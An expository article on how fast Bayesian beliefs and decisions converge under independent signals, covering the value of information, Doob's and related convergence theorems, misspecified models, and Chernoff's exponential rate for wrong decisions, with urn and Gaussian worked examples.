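# How fast Bayesian learning from independent signals converges, and what each further signal is worth

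## Signals, beliefs and the value of a sample

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. As she collects more independent observations, her beliefs converge to the truth, and her expected payoff converges to what she would get if she knew the truth. When there are only finitely many hypotheses, the gap between the two payoffs shrinks exponentially.

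The speed of learning matters most when one more observation costs little compared with a wrong decision. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, mention safety tests of aircraft and the final phase of clinical trials. In such cases it makes sense to run many tests, and the practical problem is when to stop.

### The state and the signals

The *state* is the unknown fact that decides which action is best. In the simplest case it has two possible values, L and H. For example, L could mean that a drug does nothing and H that it works. The decision maker's *prior*, q, is the probability she gives to H before she sees any evidence. A *signal* is one random observation whose distribution depends on the state. Moscarini and Smith assume that every outcome possible in one state is also possible in the other, so no single observation can rule out either state.

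The signals are *independent given the state*, meaning that once the state is fixed, the outcome of one signal does not affect the probabilities for the next. When the state is unknown, the signals depend on each other, because each one gives information about the state and therefore about the likely outcome of the next.

*The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) describes an urn of ten balls, with six red and four green in state L, and four red and six green in state H. The decision maker draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. Green is evidence for H and red for L, and in either state the colour favours the true state with probability 0.6. If she initially considers the states equally likely, her probability of drawing green is 0.50 on the first draw, and 0.52 on the second if the first ball was green.

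In the Gaussian example the signal is a number, like a reading from a noisy instrument. It follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1, and with mean 0 in state L and mean 1 in state H. A reading of 3 is strong evidence for H and a reading of 0.5 doesn't favour either state, whereas every ball from the urn carries equally strong evidence.

In both examples the decision maker ends by betting on a state. She gets a payoff of 1 if her bet matches the state and 0 otherwise.

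### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of L. The posterior odds (the odds after the evidence) equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence in H divided by its probability in L. For continuous signals such as the Gaussian one, probability densities replace probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

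A posterior belief depends on the prior as much as on the evidence. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a medical test that comes out positive for 95% of people with a condition and for 5% of people without it. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 19. If only one person in a hundred has the condition, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 19 to 99, and a person who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having it.

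Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The *log-likelihood ratio* of a signal s, written ℓ(s), is the logarithm of how much likelier s is in H than in L. Because the signals are independent given the state, their likelihood ratios multiply and their log-likelihood ratios add up. If qₙ is the probability of H after n signals, then

log[qₙ / (1 − qₙ)] = log[q / (1 − q)] + ℓ(s₁) + ℓ(s₂) + … + ℓ(sₙ).

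The statistician I. J. Good called the added term the weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, he recalls that Alan Turing used this quantity in codebreaking in 1941 and gave it a unit, the ban, for logarithms to base 10. Good says a tenth of a ban, the deciban, is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

For the urn, a green ball has ℓ = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in natural logarithms (a little under two decibans), and a red ball has ℓ = −0.405. A decision maker who thinks H has probability 0.3 has prior log-odds of log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. A green ball raises them to −0.442, or a probability of 0.391. A red ball after that would return them to −0.847, so the combined effect of any series of draws depends only on the number of green balls minus the number of red ones.

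For the Gaussian signal, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to ℓ(x) = x − 1/2. A reading halfway between the two means gives no evidence either way, and the evidence gets stronger in proportion to the distance from that midpoint. Suppose the same decision maker, whose probability of H is 0.3, sees a reading of 1.3. The log-likelihood ratio is 0.8, so her log-odds rise from −0.847 to −0.047 and her probability of H rises to 0.488. One fairly ordinary reading has moved her nearly to even odds. With the urn, that would have taken two green balls in a row.

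The expected posterior always equals the prior, so she cannot expect a signal to move her belief up or down on average. At a prior of 0.3, the urn yields green with probability 0.46 and red with probability 0.54. Green raises her belief to 0.391 and red lowers it to 0.222, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.3. Liang explains that if you expected more information to change your mind in a particular direction, you should have changed it already.

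### What a belief is worth

Suppose the decision maker must act now, and let p be the probability she gives to H. An action a with payoff u(a, H) in state H and u(a, L) in state L has expected payoff p·u(a, H) + (1 − p)·u(a, L), which is a straight line in p. The *stopping value* v(p) is the highest of these lines at p, so its graph is their upper envelope. With finitely many actions, the envelope consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. It is convex, meaning that a line segment between any two of its points never runs below it. In the betting examples, v(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms a V with its lowest point, 1/2, at p = 1/2.

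A kink marks a belief at which the best action changes. Let A be the best action in state L and B the best in state H. Write m(L) for the loss from choosing B when the state is L, and m(H) for the loss from choosing A when the state is H. The lines for A and B cross at the threshold belief

p̂ = m(L) / [m(L) + m(H)],

and the decision maker chooses B when her probability of H is at least p̂. When the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1/2. If choosing B wrongly costs three times as much as choosing A wrongly, it is 3/4, and someone who starts undecided in front of the urn needs a lead of three green balls before she switches to B. In log-odds form, she chooses B when the sum of the log-likelihood ratios reaches log[p̂/(1 − p̂)] − log[q/(1 − q)]. Her prior and her payoffs enter only through this one number, and it stays the same however many signals she collects.

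Suppose she commits to seeing n signals before she acts. She does not know what belief qₙ she will hold afterwards, but she can work out the probability of each possible belief. The *value of n signals*, V(n), is the average of the stopping value v(qₙ) over these beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. V(0) is v(q), the value of acting on the prior.

If someone simply told her the state before she acted, she could expect (1 − q)·u(A, L) + q·u(B, H). This is the *full-information value*, and it equals 1 in the betting examples. The *full-information gap* after n signals is the full-information value minus V(n). With two states and two actions, Moscarini and Smith write it as

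gap(n) = (1 − q)·m(L)·αₙ + q·m(H)·βₙ,

where αₙ is the chance that she chooses B although the state is L, and βₙ the chance that she chooses A although the state is H. The gap is nothing more than the expected cost of her mistakes. In the betting examples it is the plain probability of a wrong bet.

The *marginal value* of a signal is V(n+1) − V(n), the worth of one more signal after n. For the urn with an even prior, she bets on whichever state the ball points to and wins with probability 0.6. For the Gaussian signal she bets on H if the reading exceeds 1/2, and in either state the reading falls on the correct side with probability 0.691. The same calculation at a prior of 0.3 gives quite different worth to the same signals:

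| Prior and signal | V(0) | V(1) | Marginal value of the first signal | Gap after one signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, urn | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 0.5, Gaussian | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| 0.3, urn | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.3, Gaussian | 0.700 | 0.747 | 0.047 | 0.253 |

A second Gaussian reading, from the even prior, raises the value to 0.760, so its marginal value is 0.069.

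### Why free evidence never lowers the value

None of the marginal values in the table is negative, and none could be when signals are free, because the decision maker can always ignore an extra signal and do what she would have done without it. Good published a formal proof in 1967, in reply to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Ayer asked why a bet on a racehorse should rest on everything one knows about the race rather than on one chosen fact, if the probability given either is correct.

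Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. If an agent commits to an action before seeing the signal, its expected payoff is the average, over the signal's possible outcomes, of its expected payoff given each outcome. Acting now is worth the largest of these averages. If she sees the signal first, she can pick the best action for each outcome, so waiting is worth the average of the largest expected payoffs. The average of the maxima is never below the maximum of the averages, so waiting is worth at least as much as acting now. With the urn and an even prior, a bet on H is worth 0.6 after green and 0.4 after red, an average of 0.5, and a bet on L also averages 0.5. Choosing after the draw gives 0.6 whichever colour comes up.

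The same result follows from the shape of v. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws a straight line between the points on v at two possible posteriors. Because v is convex, the line lies on or above it, and the gap between them at the prior is the value of the signal. For the urn and an even prior, the posteriors are 0.4 and 0.6. Since v is 0.6 at both posteriors and 0.5 at the prior, the draw is worth 0.1. At a prior of 0.3, both posteriors lie on the same straight section of v, so there is no gap and the draw is worth nothing. A signal has positive value only if some outcome would make her regret the action she would have taken without it. The argument works from any belief, including the one she holds after n signals, so V(n+1) is at least V(n) for every n. It also works with more than two states or infinitely many actions because, as *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More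 Valuable* (2026) notes, the value function is a supremum of linear functions and therefore convex.

The idea predates Good. Torsell traces it to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Skyrms to two manuscript pages that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks the real contribution was the definition of what evidence is worth. That seems right, since the inequality takes only a few lines to prove once you have the definition.

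Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions. Looking must not change the state or the payoffs, and drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back changes neither. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel until a plot summary names the villain. The decision maker must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that her choice of action must not alter the probabilities of the states, and that her prior must be a proper probability distribution, one that sums to 1. Pettigrew notes that the result also changes for people who do not maximise expected utility or who have no precise probabilities.

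Even in the urn example, the guarantee holds only in the decision maker's own expectation. Good pointed out that in someone else's expectation the evidence need not raise her payoff. Suppose she gives H a probability of 0.45, so she would bet on L. By her own estimate, one draw raises her expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.60. But an onlooker who knows that the state is L can see that she is sure to win without the draw. With it, she has a 40% chance of drawing a green ball, which would raise her probability of H to 0.55 and lead her to bet wrongly on H.

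### When one signal is better than another

The table suggests that the Gaussian signal is better than the urn, but two priors and one kind of bet are not enough to establish that. One signal *Blackwell-dominates* another if it is worth at least as much for every prior and every decision problem. A *garbling* of a signal is the result of adding noise to it without using any further knowledge of the state. Nobody can gain from such noise, so a signal dominates all its garblings. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the converse for two states, that if one signal dominates another, then the other is a garbling of it. He also showed that n independent draws of the better signal then dominate n draws of the worse. The Gaussian signal does dominate the urn. Suppose each reading is reduced to a report of whether it exceeds 1/2, which is right with probability 0.691, and the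 report is then reversed at random 24% of the time. The result is right with probability 0.6 in each state, just like a ball from the urn. Adding noise to the urn signal cannot reproduce the Gaussian one, because one ball can move an even prior only to 0.4 or 0.6, while a Gaussian reading can move it arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. If the threshold belief is 0.9, a single reading is worth something to an undecided decision maker, but a single ball is not. Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions.

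## Why beliefs and decisions converge to the truth, 1949 to 2016

With two states and independent signals, V(n) converges to the full-information value, and the proof needs little more than the law of large numbers. Free evidence never lowers the value of acting, but that alone doesn't prove convergence, because V(n) could still level off at a lower value.

### The log-odds grow in proportion to the number of signals

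Suppose the state is H. Each signal s adds its log-likelihood ratio ℓ(s) to the log-odds of H, so the question is what ℓ(s) comes to on average when the signals really come from H. This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

D(H‖L) = Σ P(s | H) · log[P(s | H) / P(s | L)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes s. For continuous signals, an integral of densities replaces the sum.

The divergence D(H‖L) is positive unless the signal has the same distribution in both states. In state H, the average of P(s | L)/P(s | H) is the sum of P(s | L) over all outcomes, which is 1. If the distributions differ, this ratio varies, and because the logarithm is concave, the average of the ratio's logarithm is less than the logarithm of its average, which is log 1 = 0. D(H‖L) is minus the average of log[P(s | L)/P(s | H)], so it is positive.

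By the strong law of large numbers, the average of n independent draws from one distribution converges to its mean with probability 1 as n grows. The prior adds a fixed number to the log-odds, so its contribution vanishes when we divide the log-odds after n signals by n, and in state H the rest converges to D(H‖L). The log-odds therefore grow roughly like n·D(H‖L), and the belief qₙ goes to 1. In state L the average of ℓ(s) converges to −D(L‖H), so the log-odds fall without limit and qₙ goes to 0. Tamuz gives the proof in a few lines. An urn in state H could still yield red balls for ever, but the sequences that mislead her for ever have a total probability of zero.

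For the urn, D = 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081 in either state. For the Gaussian signal, ℓ(x) = x − 1/2 and the mean of x in state H is 1, so D = 0.5. On average, one Gaussian reading moves the log-odds about as far as six balls do. A decision maker who starts from even odds needs log-odds of 4.6 to be 99% sure, and her average log-odds reach that level after about 9 readings or 57 balls.

The two divergences need not be equal. Suppose an alarm sounds on 10% of days if a machine is faulty (H) and on 1% of days if it is working (L). Then D(H‖L) = 0.144 and D(L‖H) = 0.071, so belief in a fault grows about twice as fast when the machine is faulty as belief in a working machine does when it is working.

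These speeds describe the typical belief. The chance of a wrong decision depends on unusual runs of signals and falls more slowly.

### The expected payoff converges too

In state H, the belief qₙ goes to 1, and because the stopping value v is continuous, v(qₙ) goes to v(1) = u(B, H). In state L, qₙ goes to 0 and v(qₙ) goes to v(0) = u(A, L). For large n, the belief puts probability close to 1 on the true state, except in rare cases. Those cases have little effect on V(n), the average of v(qₙ), because v is bounded and the payoff can fall short by no more than a fixed amount. V(n) therefore converges to the average of the two limits, weighted by the prior, which is the full-information value.

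If there are finitely many actions and each state has a unique best action, a Bayesian learner choosing after every signal would, with probability 1, choose wrongly only finitely many times. Her log-odds eventually pass the threshold for the correct action and never cross back, though she cannot tell when this has happened.

Convergence also holds when she has infinitely many actions. Suppose she must name a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth, where H counts as 1 and L as 0. Her best choice is her belief qₙ, and her expected loss is qₙ(1 − qₙ). With an even prior, this loss is 0.25 before any signal and 0.24 after one ball. She never names exactly the right number, but her expected loss goes to zero.

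For the simple bet with an even prior, the values are:

| Number of signals | V(n), urn | V(n), Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 0.733 | 0.943 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.9999997 |

### From two hypotheses to infinitely many

The proof also works for any finite list of hypotheses. The log-odds of each false hypothesis against the true one fall, on average, by the divergence between them with each signal, so the false hypothesis closest to the truth determines how fast beliefs converge. Suppose the true share of green balls is 0.6 and the alternatives are 0.4 and 0.5. Each ball lowers the log-odds of the 0.4 hypothesis by 0.081 on average, but those of the 0.5 hypothesis by only 0.020, so ruling out 0.5 takes about four times as many draws.

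Leonard Savage used this kind of result in 1954 to defend personal probabilities in science against the objection that they make any conclusion as good as another. Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018) describe his argument in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. If several investigators with different priors over a finite set of hypotheses see the same growing random sample, then with high probability the evidence outweighs their initial differences.

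The investigators' priors must not be extreme, because a prior of zero on the truth corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can change.

Joseph Doob had already proved a far more general theorem in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. The unknown can be almost any object, including a real number or a probability distribution. Its true value is drawn from the decision maker's prior, and the signals are then drawn independently from the distribution that value determines. The main condition is *identifiability*, meaning that no two values of the unknown produce the same distribution of signals. Under these conditions, with probability 1, her belief concentrates on ever smaller neighbourhoods of the true value as signals accumulate.

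Doob's proof uses a *martingale*, a sequence with no predictable drift, rather than log-likelihood ratios. An observer's successive beliefs form a martingale because her expected posterior always equals her current belief. A bounded martingale converges with probability 1, so her beliefs settle. They settle on the truth because the long-run frequencies in an infinite run of signals show which distribution produced them, and by identifiability only one value of the unknown fits that distribution. Most of Miller's proof establishes a technical point, that the true value is a well-behaved (measurable) function of the data. Miller remarks that Doob's own justification was "hardly even a sketch".

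In exchange for this generality, the theorem gives no speed of convergence, and its "probability 1" is calculated from the decision maker's own prior. Beliefs converge for every true value except those in some set to which her prior gives probability zero, and that set can be enormous. If she starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three, the theorem still applies, but she will learn the truth only if the chance of heads is in fact one in three. Miller defends the theorem by arguing that a sensible prior makes the exceptional set small. With finitely many unknown numbers and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have total volume zero. Even then, the theorem does not show whether a particular value is an exception, a drawback that *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) also emphasizes.

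David Freedman showed in 1963 how badly convergence can fail. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) summarises his results for independent signals whose outcome probabilities are all unknown. If a signal has finitely many possible outcomes, belief converges to the truth exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. If it has infinitely many (it could be any whole number, say), this condition is not enough. For any two hypotheses, Freedman found a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first and yet becomes certain of the second when the first is true. In 1965 he showed that, in a topological sense, most priors fail for most hypotheses. Some priors always succeed for this problem, but one has to choose them with care. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found failures in a fairly natural problem, estimating the centre of a set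 of noisy measurements when the shape of the noise is also unknown.

Lorraine Schwartz had already given a condition in 1965 that excludes such cases. The prior must give positive probability to the hypotheses within any given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the truth, however small, and tests must exist that can distinguish the truth from hypotheses outside a neighbourhood of it. An ordinary neighbourhood can contain hypotheses that resemble the truth for common outcomes but differ badly for rare ones, and these steadily lose likelihood as rare outcomes occur. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) treats Freedman's examples as a sign that Doob's theorem lacks a condition. The theorem may satisfy a Bayesian, but anyone who wants convergence at a particular true value must restrict the choice of prior. With finitely many states and a positive prior on each, Schwartz's condition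 on the prior holds automatically.

### Agreement about the future

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people, Ann and Bob, who see the same data. It assumes *absolute continuity*, which means that any event to which Bob gives probability zero must also have probability zero for Ann. Ann is then certain that their predictions will merge, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* puts it, so that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the whole future goes to zero. The theorem requires neither independent signals nor identifiability.

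Merging is a strong kind of agreement because it covers the long run as well as the next observation. Suppose Ann spreads her prior evenly over all possible chances of heads for a coin, while Bob puts probability 1/2 on the coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest evenly. Any event that has probability zero for Bob also has probability zero for Ann, a condition called absolute continuity. Ann rightly expects to merge with Bob, because she is sure that the coin is not exactly fair and that Bob will find this out. Bob is not sure they will merge, because he thinks the coin may be exactly fair. If it is, they will soon agree closely about the next toss, but Bob will become nearly sure that the long-run share of heads is exactly one half, while Ann will always give that probability zero. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, prove that absolute continuity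 is essentially necessary for this kind of merging.

### When the model is wrong

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when a decision maker's prior puts zero probability on the truth, her belief converges to the hypothesis, among those she considers possible, with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

Liang works through a case that can be described with an urn. Two thirds of the balls are green, but the decision maker considers only two possible shares, 80% and 50%. In natural logarithms, the truth's divergence from the 80% hypothesis is 0.049 and from the 50% hypothesis 0.057, so she converges to certainty that the share is 80%. She converges slowly because her speed depends on the difference between the two divergences, which is about 0.008 per ball, and she needs some 580 balls on average to become 99% sure.

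If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, her belief never settles. If the true share in the urn example is 50% and she allows only 40% and 60%, each ball is equally likely to raise or lower her log-odds by 0.405, so they wander at random. After 400 draws she is more likely than not to be over 99% sure of one of the false hypotheses, and with enough further draws she will become just as sure of the other.

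Errors about the source of the evidence can do the same damage. Liang sets an exercise about a news outlet that sees signals correct with probability 3/4. It passes on every signal in favour of state A but falsifies some of those in favour of B. The reader knows about this bias and believes that the outlet falsifies half of the signals in favour of B. Calculating the divergences shows that, when the state is B, the reader still learns the truth if the outlet falsifies up to about 69% of these signals, but becomes certain of A if it falsifies more.

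In all these cases, the payoff she expects still rises to the full-information value as the planned sample grows, because she calculates it with her own model. Her actual average payoff need not rise.

### Signals that nobody knows how to read

Allowing for uncertainty about how the signals work may not solve the problem. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a tiny amount of such uncertainty can undo agreement.

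Their main example can be restated with urns. Green balls make up an unknown share g in state H, and red balls make up the same share g in state L. Ann is 99% sure that g lies within half a percentage point of 60%, and Bob is 99% sure that it lies within half a point of 62%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all possible values. Suppose that 60% of the balls drawn are green in the long run. Ann considers this about 9,900 times more likely in H than in L, because it matches what she expects in H. Bob expected it in neither state and considers it equally likely in both, so he learns nothing from the draws and returns to his prior. If Ann began with probability 1/3 for H and Bob with 2/3, she ends at 0.9998 and he ends at 2/3.

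Ann and Bob can both foresee this kind of outcome. Each is nearly certain of learning the truth, and nearly certain that the other will not. Acemoglu and his colleagues prove that every standard model, in which each person is sure how the signals work, has other models arbitrarily close to it in which such disagreement persists, even if both people expect the same frequency. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem still holds in these models, so Ann and Bob come to agree that 60% of future balls will be green. They differ only over what this implies about the state.

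Within one natural family of models, Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement between two people breaks down when their doubts about the frequency have fat tails, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives when the tails are thin, as in a normal distribution. They also show that when the doubt is small, the two people hold similar beliefs for many signals before they drift apart. The standard model may therefore be a good guide for someone with a few hundred signals, even where its prediction for the limit is wrong.

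In the standard model, someone who is sure that the share of green balls is either 40% or 60%, but sees 55% for ever, grows certain that it is 60% (H). Oddly, she keeps expecting 60% from the next draws, however long the record of 55% becomes.

An error shared by all the signals has a similar effect. Suppose all the Gaussian readings come from one instrument whose zero is off by an unknown amount, drawn once from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each reading also has its own independent noise, as before. Averaging many readings removes the independent noise but not the shared error, so infinitely many readings are worth exactly as much as one reading with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the simple bet with an even prior, V(1) is 0.673, V(10) is 0.801 and V(100) is 0.837, and the limit is 0.841. In state H the log-odds settle at a random level that averages 2,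 which corresponds to a belief of 0.88, and about 16% of the time that level is below zero.

Doob's theorem applies here, but it implies only that she learns the sum of the state and the error, and the data cannot separate the two. In Belot's example, tossing a coin can reveal its bias but never whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A second instrument with its own independent error would help her more than any number of further readings from the first.

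### The dispute over what the theorems justify

Savage and others took convergence as an answer to the charge that Bayesian belief is arbitrary. Critics replied that the general theorems establish only what a Bayesian must believe about her own future, not that she will reach the truth. Belot argues that the problem is worse, because the theorems rule out reasonable modesty on her part.

Belot's main example is a decision maker who sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the whole string is periodic. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. She is *open-minded* if, whatever she has seen, some continuation would raise her probability of "periodic" to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. An adversary can then build a string that keeps her changing her mind forever, by alternating stretches of digits that raise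 her probability to at least one half with stretches that lower it below one half. Belot proves that such strings are typical in a topological sense. The strings that don't have this effect form a *meagre* set, which topologists treat as negligible. Yet her own prior gives the set of strings that keep her changing her mind a probability of zero. A closed-minded prior also fails on infinitely many strings. Belot grants that any method of guessing would face the same difficulty, but he objects to the Bayesian's certainty that she will succeed.

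Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the certainty of convergence comes from *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Some Bayesians reject this rule, and without it a decision maker can consistently doubt that her beliefs will converge to the truth. Savage's theorem still holds without the rule, because for finitely many hypotheses he needed only a version of the law of large numbers that does not assume countable additivity.

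Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against people who assign a single precise probability to everything. He says it does not extend neatly to people with imprecise opinions, and counts this in favour of imprecision.

Cisewski and her colleagues instead object to using topological typicality as the standard. In this sense, a typical infinite sequence of coin tosses has no long-run frequency of heads, so anyone who based her prior on topology would have to be certain that the frequency never settles down. This objection seems serious, because it means that Belot's standard would itself require extreme opinions. They propose judging modesty by whether new evidence can bring rival investigators to agree.

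None of this undermines the two-state result. By the strong law, beliefs converge to the truth in both state L and state H, as long as the prior puts positive probability on each. Belot himself counts learning the bias of a coin among the easy problems. A decision maker with two states does have to defend her model of the signals, because the theorems of Doob and Savage assume it is correct.

Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that most of Belot's worries lose their force if one reads convergence as a claim about a large but finite number of observations. A Bayesian learner then needs to think only that she will very probably be close to the truth after enough signals, and she can work out how many that is.

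## Chernoff's rate for the chance of a wrong decision, 1938 to 1960

With two states and two actions, the full-information gap is the expected loss from the decision maker's mistakes, so it shrinks as fast as the chances of those mistakes do. Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, supplied the mathematics for calculating that speed. Cramér, a Swedish probabilist, wanted to know how likely an insurance company's total claims were to far exceed their expected value. Chernoff (1952), in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, applied the same kind of result to statistical decisions. The chance of a mistake after n signals falls roughly like ρⁿ, where the *Chernoff index* ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the signal.

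### Why the familiar limit theorems do not give the rate

Suppose the state is H. The decision maker wrongly chooses A when the sum of her log-likelihood ratios, Sₙ = ℓ(s₁) + … + ℓ(sₙ), is below the threshold k set by her prior and payoffs. This happens when the average Sₙ/n is below k/n, which is close to zero when n is large. The mean of this average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(H‖L) for every n. A wrong decision therefore requires the average to fall below its mean by about D(H‖L), which is 0.5 for the Gaussian signal and 0.081 for the urn. When the average of many independent draws ends a fixed distance from its mean, the event is called a *large deviation*.

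The law of large numbers implies that the probability of a large deviation goes to zero, but not how fast. The central limit theorem gives more detail, but as Baker (2022) explains in *Consumer Theory for Cheap Information*, it describes the average within roughly 1/√n of its mean, and mistakes happen much further out. The normal approximation still has a small absolute error there, because the true and approximate probabilities are both tiny, but one can be thousands of times the other. Cramér studied the ratio between them and found that, for a skewed distribution, it goes to zero or infinity once the deviation, measured in standard deviations of the sum, grows faster than the sixth root of n. The deviation that causes a mistake does grow faster than that, like the square root of n.

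The machine alarm goes off on 10% of days if the machine is faulty and 1% if it is working. The normal approximation implies that the chance of a mistake falls at an exponential rate of 0.045 per day when the machine is working and 0.020 per day when it is faulty. The correct rate is 0.0256 in both states. Over 500 days, the difference between 0.045 and 0.0256 amounts to a factor of more than 10,000.

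Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026) sort deviations by size in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*. The probability of a deviation of order 1/√n doesn't fall as n grows. The probability falls as a power of n for deviations of order √(log n / n), and exponentially for fixed deviations. A choice between two fixed hypotheses belongs to the last case.

### An exponential upper bound

The bound starts from *Markov's inequality*, which applies to any quantity that is never negative. The probability that the quantity reaches a positive level *a* is at most its mean divided by *a*, because otherwise those cases alone would make the mean larger than it is.

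Markov's inequality applied directly to Sₙ would be useless, since Sₙ can be negative, so the proof applies it to an exponential. For any t > 0, the event Sₙ < k is the same as the event exp(−t·Sₙ) > exp(−t·k). Markov's inequality then gives, for the chance βₙ of choosing A in state H,

βₙ ≤ exp(t·k) · E[exp(−t·Sₙ) | H].

The signals are independent given the state, so the expected value of the exponential of the sum is the product of n identical factors, each equal to E[exp(−t·ℓ) | H]. Since exp(−t·ℓ(x)) is the likelihood ratio f(x|L)/f(x|H) raised to the power t, and the average runs over the density f(x|H), each factor is

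h(t) = ∫ f(x|L)ᵗ · f(x|H)¹⁻ᵗ dx.

Statisticians call h the *Hellinger transform* of the signal. The bound becomes

βₙ ≤ exp(t·k) · h(t)ⁿ.

It holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that makes it smallest. For large n, that means minimising h. At t = 0 and t = 1 the integral is just the integral of a density, so h(0) = h(1) = 1. Between these points h is strictly convex, with slope −D(H‖L) at 0 and D(L‖H) at 1, so it dips below 1 and has a single lowest point, τ. The Chernoff index is the value there:

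ρ = min over t in [0,1] of ∫ f(x|L)ᵗ · f(x|H)¹⁻ᵗ dx.

*Chernoff information* is C = −log ρ, and the bound reads βₙ ≤ exp(τ·k) · exp(−C·n).

For the Gaussian signal, h(t) works out to exp(−t(1−t)/2). It is lowest at t = 1/2, so ρ = exp(−1/8) = 0.8825 and C = 0.125. For the urn, with a sum in place of the integral,

h(t) = 0.6ᵗ · 0.4¹⁻ᵗ + 0.4ᵗ · 0.6¹⁻ᵗ,

which is also lowest at 1/2. There ρ = 2√0.24 = 0.9798 and C = 0.0204. The alarm treats the two states differently, so its minimum is off centre, at t = 0.41, where ρ = 0.9748 and C = 0.0256.

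This short argument is now known as the Chernoff bound, but Chernoff attributed it to his colleague Herman Rubin. In an interview with the statistician Bather, he said that he had not known Cramér's work and had found the exponential rate by a much longer argument. Rubin then showed him an easier way to do part of it. Chernoff left Rubin's name out of the published paper because the proof looked trivial, and was unhappy about this later, when the bound made him famous among electrical engineers.

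### Why the bound is nearly exact

The upper bound alone would allow βₙ to fall much faster than the bound does. *Cramér's theorem* establishes that −(1/n)·log βₙ converges to C, so the bound has the right exponent.

Cramér proved this by changing the probabilities so that the rare event becomes an ordinary one. Define a new density

g(x) = f(x|L)^τ · f(x|H)^(1−τ) / ρ,

where dividing by ρ makes the total probability 1. Since h has slope zero at τ, the mean of ℓ under g is exactly zero. If the signals came from g, the sum Sₙ would wander without drift, and for large n it would end below k about half the time. Rearranging the definition gives f(x|H) = ρ · exp(τ·ℓ(x)) · g(x), and multiplying over n signals gives

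βₙ = ρⁿ · E_g[exp(τ·Sₙ), counted only when Sₙ < k].

The exponential inside the expected value on the right is tiny unless Sₙ ends within a few units of k. The spread of a sum without drift grows like √n, so the sum ends that close with a probability of order 1/√n. The expected value therefore falls only like 1/√n, and ρⁿ determines the exponential rate.

The density g also describes what misleading samples look like. For the urn, g gives green and red probability 1/2 each, so if six balls in ten are green and the decision maker decides wrongly, usually about half of her draws were red. Misleading Gaussian samples look as if they came from a normal distribution centred on 1/2. In the alarm example, the alarm sounds on about 4% of days in the misleading samples.

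### Why the state, the prior and the payoffs drop out

In state L the mistake is to choose B, which happens when Sₙ reaches k. The same steps lead to E[exp(t·ℓ) | L], which equals h(1 − t), so the bound has the same minimum as in the other state. Moscarini and Smith call it remarkable that the index does not depend on the state.

Intuitively, both kinds of mistake become rare at the same rate because most mistakes in either state come from near-ties, samples with Sₙ close to zero. A sample with Sₙ = 0 is by definition equally probable in both states, so near-ties must become rare at the same speed in both. For example, a record in which the alarm sounded on 4% of days is about as likely from a faulty machine as from a working one. Belief in a fault typically grows about twice as fast as belief in a working machine, but the chance of missing a fault and the chance of wrongly reporting one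 both fall at a rate of 0.0256 per day.

Her prior and payoffs affect the gap by determining k, which multiplies the two error chances by constants, and how much each mistake counts. Neither effect grows with n. By Chernoff's theorem, as stated in *Information divergences and likelihood ratios of Poisson processes and point patterns* (2024), the smallest achievable error after n signals is exp(−(1+o(1))·C·n) for any prior that gives both states positive probability, where o(1) goes to zero as n grows.

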